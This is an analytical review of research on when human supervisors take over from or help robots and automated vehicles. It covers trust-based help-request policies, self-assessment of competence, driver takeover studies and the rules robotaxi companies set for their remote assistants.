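Direct control did worse than full autonomy on every objective measure, including time and joystick movement, although the difference in success rate wasn't significant. People still ranked direct control higher on average. That difference wasn't significant either, so it is weak evidence of a general preference, but some people clearly disliked the autonomous robot.

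People who preferred the joystick had a good reason, because the autonomous mode didn't let them choose their bite. One participant acknowledged that autonomy was the fastest and easiest method but complained that it didn't account for "the marshmallow I wanted." The success rate doesn't capture this failure, since the software chose the target in the autonomous trials. People who preferred the joystick may therefore have cared about getting the right food and not about control for its own sake.

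An earlier experiment in the same paper is better evidence that people value control itself. Ten people used a robot arm to pick up each of three objects, once with late assistance and once with continuous assistance. Continuous assistance was faster and needed less joystick movement, and people recognised that it was quick. But they felt less in control with it, and one person disliked feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own." They tended to prefer late assistance, though again the preference was not statistically significant.

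In the harder feeding task, by contrast, people significantly preferred continuous assistance to late assistance. Positioning the fork took many joystick movements and switches between control modes, so people had more to gain from help. They may therefore be willing to give up more control as a task becomes harder for them. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the experiments used different robots and participants, and late assistance was particularly unhelpful in the feeding task, where it often arrived after the person had done the hardest part.

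Some people preferred control because it made the work more interesting or made them feel more capable. In the maze experiment, participants called free switching "more stressful and demanding" than autonomy but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it. One person in the feeding experiment said that full autonomy made them feel inadequate. An operator in the search missions found it less stressful but more frustrating to watch the robots without being able to help. In the break-even calculation, enjoying the driving reduces the burden of taking over, so a supervisor who enjoys it may reasonably take over even when the robot is slightly better at the task.

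People may also overestimate how well they do by hand. In the caregiver study by Olatunji and colleagues, participants rated their performance on the hard task higher when they drove (4.5 out of 5) than when they used the autonomous mode (4.2), but 10 completed every part of it manually and 11 with autonomy. On the easy task, they rated themselves lower when they drove (3.7 against 4.3), although 19 completed it manually and 17 with autonomy. These differences in completion are too small to show which mode was better. Trials in the autonomous condition also counted as manual if the person ended up driving most of the task. Still, there is no sign that people's ratings tracked how much of the task they finished.

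People don't necessarily lose this impression when they fail. In the feeding experiment, 19 people failed at least once with direct control, but only two of them commented on their own performance. Others blamed the system, the joystick or their view of the plate. Of the eight people who saw the autonomous robot fail, five criticised its software. Supervisors who blame the equipment for failed takeovers have little reason to stop taking over.

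Whether it's reasonable to give up performance for control depends partly on who is affected by the worse performance. A person who uses a robot arm to eat may accept a slower meal to control how the fork moves. In a search for survivors, the operator may enjoy driving the robot, but a casualty suffers from the delay.

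## Robots that ask for help first

A robot can avoid an unwanted interruption by handing over the task before its supervisor steps in. Most operators in the tunnel study said they would prefer this to judging for themselves when the robot needed help. But every request takes up the supervisor's time, so a robot that asks about everything saves no labour. Mangalindan and colleagues used their model of trust from the shelf-picking experiment to decide when the can-collecting arm should ask for help.

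### The 0.73 threshold

Under the policy, the arm never asks for help with an easy can. It asks for help with a hard can unless the probability that the supervisor is in the high-trust state is above about 0.73.

A one-step calculation, which is not in the paper, nearly reproduces this policy by counting only the points from the current can. A request earns 1 point, because people always help when asked. An attempt at a hard can earns 1.25 points on average if the supervisor doesn't interrupt, and nothing if the supervisor takes over. Trying therefore earns 1.25*r* points on average, where *r* is the probability that the supervisor relies on the arm. This is more than asking earns only if *r* is above 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8.

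If *b* is the probability of high trust, the model's reliance rates at hard cans give

*r* = 0.94*b* + 0.43(1 − *b*) = 0.43 + 0.51*b*.

This exceeds 0.8 when *b* is above 0.37 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.73. For an easy can, an uninterrupted attempt is worth 2.79 points on average. Even low-trust supervisors allow 97% of attempts, so trying is worth at least 2.7 points and the arm has no reason to ask for help.

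Mangalindan and colleagues also account for later cans in their own calculation. They treat the job as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which part of the situation (here, trust) is hidden. An algorithm then finds the policy with the highest total score over many cans, discounting points by 1% for each can of delay.

Looking ahead hardly changes the threshold because high trust adds few points in this game. Even with a supervisor certain to be in the high-trust state, trying a hard can earns 0.94 × 1.25 ≈ 1.18 points, compared with 1 for asking. Asking and trying also have similar effects on trust near the threshold. If the probability of high trust is 0.73, the fitted model implies that it will average 0.77 after a request and 0.74 after an attempt.

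The arm begins with an estimate of 0.82, so it tries the first hard can. If it crashes, the published update rule lowers the estimate to 0.57, and the arm asks for help with the next hard can. Each request raises the estimate, to 0.63, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.75, so the arm tries again after four requests. A takeover has the same effect as a crash under this rule. After a crash or takeover at a hard can, the arm makes two to five requests, depending on how high the estimate was beforehand. A much simpler robot that counted its recent crashes and takeovers would behave nearly the same way.

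The number of requests depends on the model's estimate of how likely a request at a hard can is to move a supervisor from low to high trust. That estimate is very uncertain, at 0.13 with a standard error of 0.17. In the model, successes at easy cans don't restore trust, so only requests can bring it back above the threshold. If the estimate had been zero, the arm would have asked for help with every hard can after its first crash.

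### Testing the policy

Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 20 new participants and analysed data from 18. Each person supervised the arm for two blocks of 40 cans, half easy and half hard, in random order. In one block the arm followed the trust-based policy, and in the other it never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 without requests (p = 0.0007).

The researchers chose a robot that never asks for help as the comparison because never asking is the best policy for a robot that ignores trust. But at the average takeover rate, trying a hard can earns 1.02 points, only slightly more than the 1 point for asking, so a robot that asked for help with every hard can should have scored almost the same. Including one would have helped to show whether the arm gained from asking at the right times or just from asking.

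The improvement is also much larger than the model predicts. Based on the researchers' averages, a robot that never asks for help should score about 76 points per block. If requests kept every supervisor in the high-trust state, the average would be only about 79. The model therefore predicts a gain of at most about 3 points, but the medians differed by 15.

The researchers report that the arm collected more cans by itself when it followed the trust-based policy, although it attempted fewer. With four or more requests in a block, one would expect it to collect fewer hard cans alone, even if nobody interrupted it. Luck may account for some of the gap, because each crash that becomes a success adds 7 points, but the low p-value makes luck unlikely to be the whole explanation. Supervisors may also have responded to requests more strongly than the model allows.

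The scoring also contributes to the gain, because requested help earns a point but the same work after a takeover doesn't. If both earned the same amount, *V*, asking would be worth *V* and trying would be worth 1.25*r* + *V*(1 − *r*). Trying would be better whenever *V* was below 1.25, whatever the value of *r*. The arm would therefore have no immediate reason to ask if both earned 0 points or both earned 1, and the supervisor's trust wouldn't affect the choice.

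Mangalindan and colleagues chose this scoring to limit human effort and discourage unnecessary interruptions. The choice makes sense for studying when supervisors step in, but it also favours a robot that asks for help. If people took over at hard cans as often as in the first experiment, giving those takeovers 1 point each would add nearly 4 points to the score of the robot that never asks.

Requested help could deserve a higher value because a supervisor who expects a request can look away until it comes, while one who has to interrupt at the right moment must keep watching the arm. But the experiment didn't measure the burden of watching, so the 1-point difference is an assumption about it.

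### Do requests build trust?

The 0.13 estimate, which applies only to hard cans, is the main evidence from the shelf-picking model that asking for help can repair trust. At easy cans, the estimated effect of requests on trust is zero, although the standard error for a low-trust supervisor is 0.34. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that a request at a hard can makes the arm seem cautious, which reassures people who expect it to fail.

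In the model, the arm is more likely to restore low trust by attempting a hard can than by asking for help. An attempt succeeds and restores trust about 21% of the time (0.43 × 0.75 × 0.64). Including the small chance of recovery after crashes and takeovers, the total is about 29%, compared with 13% for a request. These figures are imprecise, but they don't support the researchers' description of the policy as building trust when trust is low. Asking does more to protect trust that is already high. In the model, the arm has about a 10% chance of losing a supervisor's high trust if it attempts a hard can, and no chance if it asks for help.

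The questionnaire results from the second experiment seem more favourable. People's average trust score was 44.0 before they began, 44.9 after the block without requests and 50.7 after the block with the trust-based policy. The scores after the two blocks differed significantly (p = 0.034), but the rise from the starting score to 50.7 fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

Three of the questionnaire's 14 questions ask how often the robot will provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people. A robot that asks for help would be expected to score higher on these. An average rise of 27 points on those three questions would account for the whole difference between the blocks, even if nobody thought the arm was better at collecting cans. People had also just earned more points with the arm that asked, which may have improved their opinion of it.

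In Mangalindan and Srivastava's equation for the two-task experiment, trust declines by the usual 8%, and a request then adds 0.52 points at a hard can or 0.26 at an easy one. They conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust, but whether it does depends on the starting level of trust. Starting from 7, trust barely changes after a request at a hard can and falls by 0.3 after one at an easy can. Trust increases only if it was below 6.5 before a request at a hard can, or below about 3.3 before one at an easy can.

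### Asking a busy supervisor

In the two-task experiment, the arm could also choose its action based on how well the supervisor was tracking the moving ball. Mangalindan and Srivastava's policy predicts trust and tracking over five trials, chooses the action with the highest expected score, and repeats the calculation at the next trial. It estimates trust from takeovers and tracking scores, so people don't have to keep rating the robot.

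This policy again never asks for help at easy cans. At hard cans, it always asks when engagement in the tracking task is below 5 out of 10. At higher engagement, it asks only when trust is low, and the trust threshold for asking falls as tracking improves.

A one-step calculation explains most of this policy as well. The scores for collecting cans are the same, so trying is still the better choice only if the supervisor relies on the arm with a probability above 0.8. In the fitted equation for reliance, this means trust must be above 20.4 − 2*E*, where *E* is engagement. With an engagement of 8, the arm should try if trust is above 4.4. With an engagement of 5, trust would have to be above 10.4, which is above the top of the scale, so the arm should ask.

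Requests could also help with the tracking task, because the arm stops moving when it asks for help, so the supervisor can finish following the ball before picking up the joystick. In the fitted equation, though, tracking scores are only about 2 percentage points higher with requests in three of four comparisons, and about 2 points lower in the fourth.

Mangalindan and Srivastava tested the policy on five people, who each supervised 30 cans with the policy and 30 with a robot that always tried. The median combined score was 65.75 with the policy and 57 without it, but this result is only suggestive because there were so few participants.

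People interrupted the arm 16 times when it could ask for help and 23 times when it always tried. This doesn't necessarily mean that people were more willing to leave the arm alone when it could ask, because asking also gave them fewer attempts to interrupt. The arm made 75 attempts at hard cans when it always tried, so if all 23 interruptions happened there, the takeover rate was 31%. If it asked for help with a third of the hard cans when it could, it made 50 attempts, and 16 interruptions on those would be a takeover rate of 32%.

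### Robots that estimate their own chances

The policies for the can-collecting arm predict what the supervisor will do, but they don't estimate the arm's success rates, which the experimenters set and supplied. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to estimate its own chance of success, and it can report the estimate to its supervisor instead of deciding alone when to ask for help.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested such reports with 155 people online. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal and could switch between driving it and letting it drive itself. The map showed only the area near the robot and the places it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course while it drove itself.

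Before the task, the software simulated the drive 100 times. It compared how far the simulated results rose above and fell below an acceptable level, then summarised the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received these reports and others received reports chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

People failed significantly less often with calculated reports than without reports. They also gave up on more tasks, perhaps because they learned from a bad report that the route was dangerous. Their trust ratings hardly changed, but they drove more themselves when the report was bad and let the robot drive more when the report was good. The reports therefore helped people decide which tasks to leave to the robot, a benefit that a trust questionnaire would not measure.

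A report made before the task can go out of date, for instance if debris falls across the route. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, describe a robot that updates its confidence during the task:

1. The software simulates the drive and predicts where the robot should be at each moment.
2. Once a second, it compares the robot's real position with the prediction.
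3. If the real position would have been very unlikely in the simulations, it simulates the rest of the drive with everything the robot has since learned.
4. It then reports the new confidence level to the supervisor.

The comparison gives a score near 1 when events match the predictions and near 0 when events are surprising. In simulated drives, the score averaged 0.88 when the software had information about a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when it didn't, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path.

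Checking for surprises took about 0.003 seconds, but each new set of simulations took 46 seconds on average. The robot was supposed to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving time, not counting time spent on simulations. Making the robot less sensitive to surprises saves computing time but makes the reports less accurate.

An earlier version, in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), outperformed simpler methods on a delivery task. But neither paper tests whether the updates lead people to make better decisions, and the 2024 paper includes only a small demonstration with a human supervisor.

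Surprise also can't be used to alert the supervisor to an obstacle before the robot encounters it. In the simulated drives with both obstacles, the robot's confidence was high until the robot reached the rough ground after about 20 seconds. Its confidence fell almost to zero when it found the wall, at about 40 seconds. A supervisor would have learned that the route was impossible only when the robot was in front of the wall.

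### Asking when help would be useful

A robot that correctly predicts its own failure may still gain nothing by asking for help, because the supervisor may not know what to do. This was the case for many novices in the tunnel study. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used data from that study to train a robot to decide when to ask based on both its own progress and how useful help is likely to be.

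The software learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after human help, using the robot's recent movement, how much new ground it has covered, and a map of nearby obstacles. A learned policy then decides whether to ask for help. In practice, the robot asks mostly when little progress is predicted alone, and more often if help is also predicted to work.

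Twenty people, most of them novices, supervised a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. Each person did three 10-minute sessions in random order. The robot never asked for help in one session, followed a fixed rule for asking in another, and used the learned policy in the third. Under the fixed rule, the robot asked for help if it moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10 seconds.

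| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with the learned policy than with the fixed rule, and it interrupted people less. This is better evidence for well-timed requests than the shelf-picking test, because the robot that asked more often explored less. The area explored also doesn't depend on how many points the researchers gave for each kind of help.

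The share of successful requests is a less reliable measure. A request counted as successful if the person helped and the robot made progress before the next request. Requests came about every 35 seconds with the fixed rule and every 56 seconds with the learned policy, so the robot had more time to make progress after each request under the learned policy.

Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments in a simulator with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with help. The help came from a model of how people place waypoints, and the model always responded immediately, so help from real people may be less useful.

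Trust did not differ significantly between the three sessions. Average trust was highest with the fixed rule. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because the rule makes the robot ask for help after failures that people can see, such as stopping. A robot can therefore ask at better times without gaining more trust. People said requests were most useful when they were busy checking photographs, since they no longer had to watch the robot constantly.

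### Recovering alone and planning ahead

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects stalled progress in robot arms that learn from human corrections, and tries to recover before involving anyone. It estimates how close the arm is to finishing and adds up how far its recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. Unlike the fitted progress rule for human takeovers, this measure also detects an arm that hovers without getting further from finishing. If the shortfall grows too large, the system finds a similar problem in its records of past corrections and steers the arm towards a state from which it previously made progress.

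The researchers tested the recovery system on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. People controlled the arm for 14.6% of the steps in training, compared with 34.3% when the same learning method ran without the system. The arm's final success rate was 88% with the system and 81% without it. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance, but the reduction in human work is much larger.

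*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that asks for different kinds of help depending on the problem. It asks the user a question if an instruction is ambiguous, but requests more training if none of its possible actions would work. For example, if a user asks for "the cup" when there are two, the robot can ask which one they mean. If it can't grip either cup, clarifying the instruction won't help, so it requests training instead.

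A robot can also plan its work around likely takeovers. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that chose routes for a simulated automated car. The car could meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck on the way, and the driver could take over. The planner used a model of drivers' trust and takeovers from an earlier online study of 100 people. It looked for routes that visited three junctions in order, kept trust above the lowest of seven levels, and made high trust likely at the end.

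Twenty-one people tried these routes and the shortest ones in a driving simulator. The drives met all the requirements 85% of the time on the planned routes and 77.5% on the shortest routes. Average trust was 4.60 on the planned routes and 4.39 on the shortest. The improvement is small, and since the requirements include trust, it doesn't show that the planned routes were safer. A planner could keep trust high by avoiding situations the car handles badly, leaving the driver unprepared if one came up later.

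### When the robot's estimate is wrong

The policy for the can-collecting arm depends heavily on knowing the arm's success rate. The table shows the same one-step calculation for other success rates on hard cans, assuming supervisors behave as before.

| Success rate | Average score if nobody interrupts | Reliance needed for trying to pay | When the arm should try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | More than 1 | Never |
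| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.80 | Probability of high trust above 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.63 | Above 0.38 |
| 0.85 | 1.95 | 0.51 | Above 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.43 | Above 0.01 |

Trust affects the decision only if the success rate is between about 0.72 and 0.90. A modest error in the arm's estimate of its own success rate could therefore affect the decision more than anything it learns about the supervisor.

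Suppose the arm's software estimates a success rate of 0.75 when the true rate is 0.50. With a high-trust supervisor, the arm will keep trying and lose about 0.5 points per hard can, when it could have earned 1 by asking. Underestimating the success rate can lose as many points. If the software estimates 0.70 and the true rate is 0.95, the arm earns 1 point by asking when it could have averaged 2.5 by trying.

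Overconfidence is easier to discover than excessive caution, because an overconfident arm crashes. An arm that always asks for help never produces the unaided successes that would show it was too cautious.

People may not correct the robot's mistakes either. In the grid experiment, Conlon and colleagues found that participants tended to follow the confidence reports whether or not they were accurate. A random report of "very good" could therefore encourage someone to let the robot handle a dangerous route. Each person saw only about four reports, so they had little chance to learn that the random ones were useless. People who work with a robot for weeks might learn to ignore bad reports, and possibly good ones too.

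Systems that watch for stalled progress can fail in similar ways. Deng and colleagues warn that theirs may act too early or too late if it misjudges how close the arm is to finishing. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* concludes that robots should be able to request help and supervisors should be able to step in unasked. But if a supervisor has stopped watching because the robot usually asks, a late request is particularly risky, since the supervisor may not notice the problem in time to step in.

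## Takeovers in automated vehicles

The supervisor of a partly automated car is the driver inside it, who can be killed if they leave the automation on for too long, whereas the people who supervised the can-collecting arm could only lose points. People in distant offices supervise driverless cars, mostly by giving the cars guidance instead of driving them.

Engineers grade vehicle automation by level. At level 1, the car controls either its speed or its steering. At level 2, it controls both, but the driver must still watch the road. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and alerts the driver when to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver in the conditions it was built for.

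### Why drivers interrupt working automation

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm et al., 2024) reports a study in which Porsche employees commuted for a week in a car with level 1 automation. The car set its speed from map data and traffic signs, slowed down for curves, and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steered. After each intervention, the driver recorded the reason on a phone. The researchers kept the data of 17 of the 26 drivers. These 17 intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes on average.

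| Reason for the intervention | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Going slightly faster than the speed limit |
| Traffic that the system wasn't designed for | 27.7% | Braking to give way or for a red light |
| Wrong map or sensor information | 12.3% | The car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% | |

(The shares give each driver equal weight.)

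Braking for a red light is like taking over at an obstructed can, except that the driver knows for certain that the automation will fail. Red lights and give-way situations account for about a fifth of all interventions and are the clearest cases of drivers anticipating difficulty. Corrections of wrong information could be anticipatory or reactive, since the driver may have noticed the error before or after the car acted on it.

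In more than half the interventions, the system was working as designed and the driver wanted something different, such as a higher speed through a roundabout. These interventions were probably so common because pressing a pedal takes almost no effort, so in the comparison model of takeovers even a small improvement is worth stepping in for. The shelf-picking experiment couldn't show this kind of takeover, because supervisors gained nothing by having the arm collect a can their preferred way.

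The total also includes events that aren't takeovers in the usual sense. In nearly a fifth of the interventions, the driver only changed the system's target speed on a straight road, and the automation stayed in control. The drivers were also experienced with the system and knew their routes. Schwager and colleagues chose them because newcomers in earlier tests had used the system more cautiously and taken time to start correcting it.

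Among 17 drivers, those who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system (a correlation of −0.60). Schwager and colleagues argue that interventions matter more in situations the system was designed for, because only those interventions correlated significantly with satisfaction. But the correlation was −0.53 for those interventions and −0.32 for the rest, and with so few drivers, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

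Other studies have recorded takeovers without asking drivers for their reasons. Schwager and colleagues describe two that used data from a large project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One classified 428 times the automation switched off for 14 Cadillac drivers. The other grouped 739 takeovers by 16 Cadillac and Tesla drivers according to what the car did next, such as braking, accelerating or swerving. A driver may brake because the automation is about to fail or because they want to leave at the next exit, and these reasons are hard to distinguish using vehicle data.

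### Closing in on the vehicle ahead

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected a much larger set of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, mostly in North America. Each one has 20 seconds of video and vehicle data, centred on the moment when the automation switched off. They excluded more than three in five of these takeovers because the driver was about to make a routine manoeuvre (turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction) or because the context was unclear. This left 6,206 takeovers.

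In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off. This figure doesn't show how many of these drivers foresaw danger, because braking is a normal way to switch the automation off for any reason.

In about a third of the 6,206 takeovers, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is a standard measure of danger in this situation. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

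If a car is closing in at a constant speed, its time to collision keeps falling until someone brakes hard enough, so the lowest value will usually come after the driver steps in, even if taking over didn't make things worse. To judge the takeovers, we would need to know whether the automation would have braked sooner.

Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers take over when the car approaches the vehicle ahead faster than a person would. They measured the approach by looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.25 per second and would hit it in 4 seconds. The test had three steps:

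1. The researchers fitted a formula for how hard people brake, given the looming, their speed and the gap. They used 822 cases in which a driver had taken over and kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds.
2. They went back to the period before a takeover and simulated one second of human driving from the same position, behind the same moving vehicle.
3. They compared the looming in the simulation with what had happened under automation.

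For comparison, the researchers used other approaches, from the same drives, in which the automation stayed on. The more the real looming exceeded the simulated looming, the more likely a takeover was.

This matches the comparison model's prediction, since drivers seem to step in when the car does worse than they would. But the formula describes people who had just taken over, and they may brake harder than in ordinary driving. A car that closes in faster than a person would is also often closing in fast by any standard, so drivers who react to every fast approach, without comparing it with their own driving, could produce a similar result.

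### Modelling how risky a situation feels

He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, offer a formula for how much risk a driver feels in a level 2 car:

perceived risk = *A* × *W*(*v*).

*A* is the difficulty of avoiding a collision, measured as the change in velocity, through braking or steering, that would make the car safe. It allows for another vehicle braking suddenly and for the driver's own car not holding its speed and course perfectly. *W* is a weight that grows with the car's speed, *v*, because a faster crash does more harm. If two cars both need to slow by 5 metres per second to be safe, the formula gives the faster one a higher risk.

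This resembles multiplying the probability of a failure by its severity, except that the difficulty of escape replaces the probability. One of the three rival models that He and colleagues tested uses probability times severity. Another is a simple equation fitted to ratings, from 0 to 10, that people gave in a simulator after another vehicle merged in front of them. In that equation, risk falls by 2.473 times the natural logarithm of the smallest gap, so halving the gap adds 2.473 × ln 2 ≈ 1.7 points. Holding a driving licence for ten more years lowers the risk by only 0.4 points.

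He et al. compared the models on ratings from two sets of simulated drives, one with merging vehicles and one with obstacles to avoid. Their own model generally had the smallest error but took longer to compute. It models what people feel, and how well it fits takeovers is unknown.

A model of perceived risk could also predict takeovers if we assume that drivers step in when the risk they perceive passes some threshold. He and colleagues mention a similar theory for ordinary driving, in which people brake and steer to keep the risk they feel below a certain level. Heavy traffic would then cause more takeovers, because it leaves drivers less room to escape. The looming results offer some indirect support, since looming also rises as the gap closes.

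However, the formula leaves out most of what the robot experiments found about expected failure. It accounts for the automation's competence only through how precisely the automation controls the car. A driver who has watched the car brake smoothly behind a hundred merging vehicles will probably tolerate a smaller gap than someone on their first drive, so the threshold would have to depend on experience. Researchers would have to estimate the size of that effect from records of takeovers, because they can't determine it from ratings of risk.

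### Traffic and takeover requests in a simulator

A takeover request is a car's signal for the driver to take over. It is a kind of help request that leaves the driver little to decide. Most simulator research measures how quickly and how well people respond to these requests. Wang and Zhou mention a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond when there was no emergency. Such times are useful for deciding how early a car should issue a request, but they don't show whether the same drivers would have stepped in without one.

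In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to study takeovers with and without a warning. They analysed data from 50 of 72 volunteers, all aged 19 to 39. Each person did four drives of about five minutes in a simulated level 3 car, which at some point began following the vehicle ahead too closely. In two drives, a message told the driver to brake when the time to collision fell below five seconds. In the other two, the car gave no warning, so any takeover was the driver's own decision. Each pair included one drive in light traffic and one in heavy traffic.

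After each drive, people rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The table shows the average of the three ratings, out of 7.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Heavy traffic lowered the ratings only when the car gave a warning. Without a warning, the average was the same in both kinds of traffic, although Correa-Jullian and colleagues conclude that silent failures are especially damaging in complex surroundings. Perhaps a car that tailgates without a warning makes such a poor impression that heavy traffic can't lower its ratings much further.

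Trust also fell over the whole session. Beforehand, 74% of people agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28% did. This agrees with the robot experiments, where trust dropped after failures. However, the car failed in all four test drives, far more often than anyone would experience on the road. The published results cover trust and not takeovers, so they can't show whether people stepped in more often in heavy traffic.

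### What remote assistants may do

Driverless cars and trucks sometimes get stuck, and their operators employ people who can help over a mobile connection. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its staff give information or advice when a truck sends a request, but cannot drive the truck remotely. The others gave similar answers, with some exceptions.

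| Company | What starts the contact | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck asks | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes a move outside its approved behaviour | Approve it or suggest another |
| Motional | The car usually stops and asks | Approve its plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | The car is uncertain | Give limited input |
| Tesla | The car or a passenger asks | Advise, change the path, move the car a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it |
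| Waymo | The car asks | Answer questions and suggest a path |
| Zoox | The car asks | Assess the scene and suggest a path |

May Mobility's answer leaves some doubt about who starts the contact, because it also mentions how often the company's staff start sessions. Tesla allows remote driving only after everything else has failed. The car must be almost at a standstill when the remote operator takes control, and the operator can't drive it faster than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

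These rules remove most of the decision that the robot experiments studied. Waymo says its assistants don't monitor cars for signs of trouble, and Tesla's staff can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. An assistant who distrusts a car therefore can't interrupt it on a hunch. The car's software decides when to involve a person, as in the help-request policies for robots. It also decides whether to follow the person's advice, and all seven companies say it will reject unsafe advice.

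Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, thinks the distinction between advising and driving matters less than the companies suggest. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together. This seems right when the assistant suggests a path and the car takes it. People in the tunnel study also only placed waypoints, and bad waypoints still got the robot into trouble.

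### How often cars ask, and why

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that none of the companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo (2026) did publish some related figures, reporting about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Together, the cars drove over four million miles a week.

These figures put only a loose limit on the number of requests. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drive about 340 miles for each hour of an assistant's time. If an average request takes 30 seconds, assistants who were always busy could answer one request for every 3 miles of driving. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would answer one for every 28 miles. Waymo also says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, so the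 cars could make many more requests than the assistants answer.

The companies were more open about what prompts a request. Aurora cites an unusual road closure, and Motional cites odd traffic controls at pickup and drop-off points. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a path around an obstacle.

Motional also gave the only figures on how the mix has changed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, after the company improved the car's ability to change lanes and steer around things. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show that cars now request help less often. But the car now seems to need much less help with these obstacles, even though they presumably look the same to the assistants as they did in 2022.

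Automated vehicles still have difficulty in other situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as the service expands to 15 American cities. In November, California banned the cars from its freeways. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled them later that month to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

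Asking a person for help doesn't always solve the problem. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that examines transport accidents, into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car's request for help was appropriate, but the remote assistant gave incorrect information, and the software relied on it instead of rejecting it.

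Markey's office asks whether a slow connection was to blame. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Both delays are short compared with the few seconds an answer takes, so it seems at least as likely that the assistant misread the scene. Waymo says it doesn't design these requests to help cars avoid collisions in real time.

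Waymo's cars still have trouble with school buses, with or without remote advice. In November 2026, federal regulators were investigating whether a software fix had worked, after reports that the cars were still passing stopped buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Remote control can also go wrong. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of Tesla's crash filings was for a collision officially classed as involving a remote operator. Nobody outside the companies can work out how often remote sessions end badly without knowing how many there are.

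### What carries over from the robot experiments

Drivers, like robot supervisors, take over when they expect the automation to fail. The clearest evidence is the Porsche study, where people braked at junctions because they knew the car wouldn't. The looming results also suggest that drivers respond to how well the car is driving compared with a person. But neither study separates a road's difficulty from the automation's failure rate on it, and the shelf-picking experiment had the same problem. To separate them, researchers could compare approaches with the same looming in Wang and Zhou's recordings and check whether drivers take over sooner on a crowded street than on an open road.

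The standards of the grocery shelf don't suit drivers, however, because a crash is so much worse than an unnecessary takeover. Suppose that a needless tap on the brake loses 1 point, a crash loses 10,000, and taking over always prevents the crash. The break-even success probability is then 0.9999, so the driver should take over whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,000. Almost all of these takeovers will turn out to be unnecessary, but they will still have been good decisions. Drivers also have only a few seconds to act, which is another reason to take over before they are sure.

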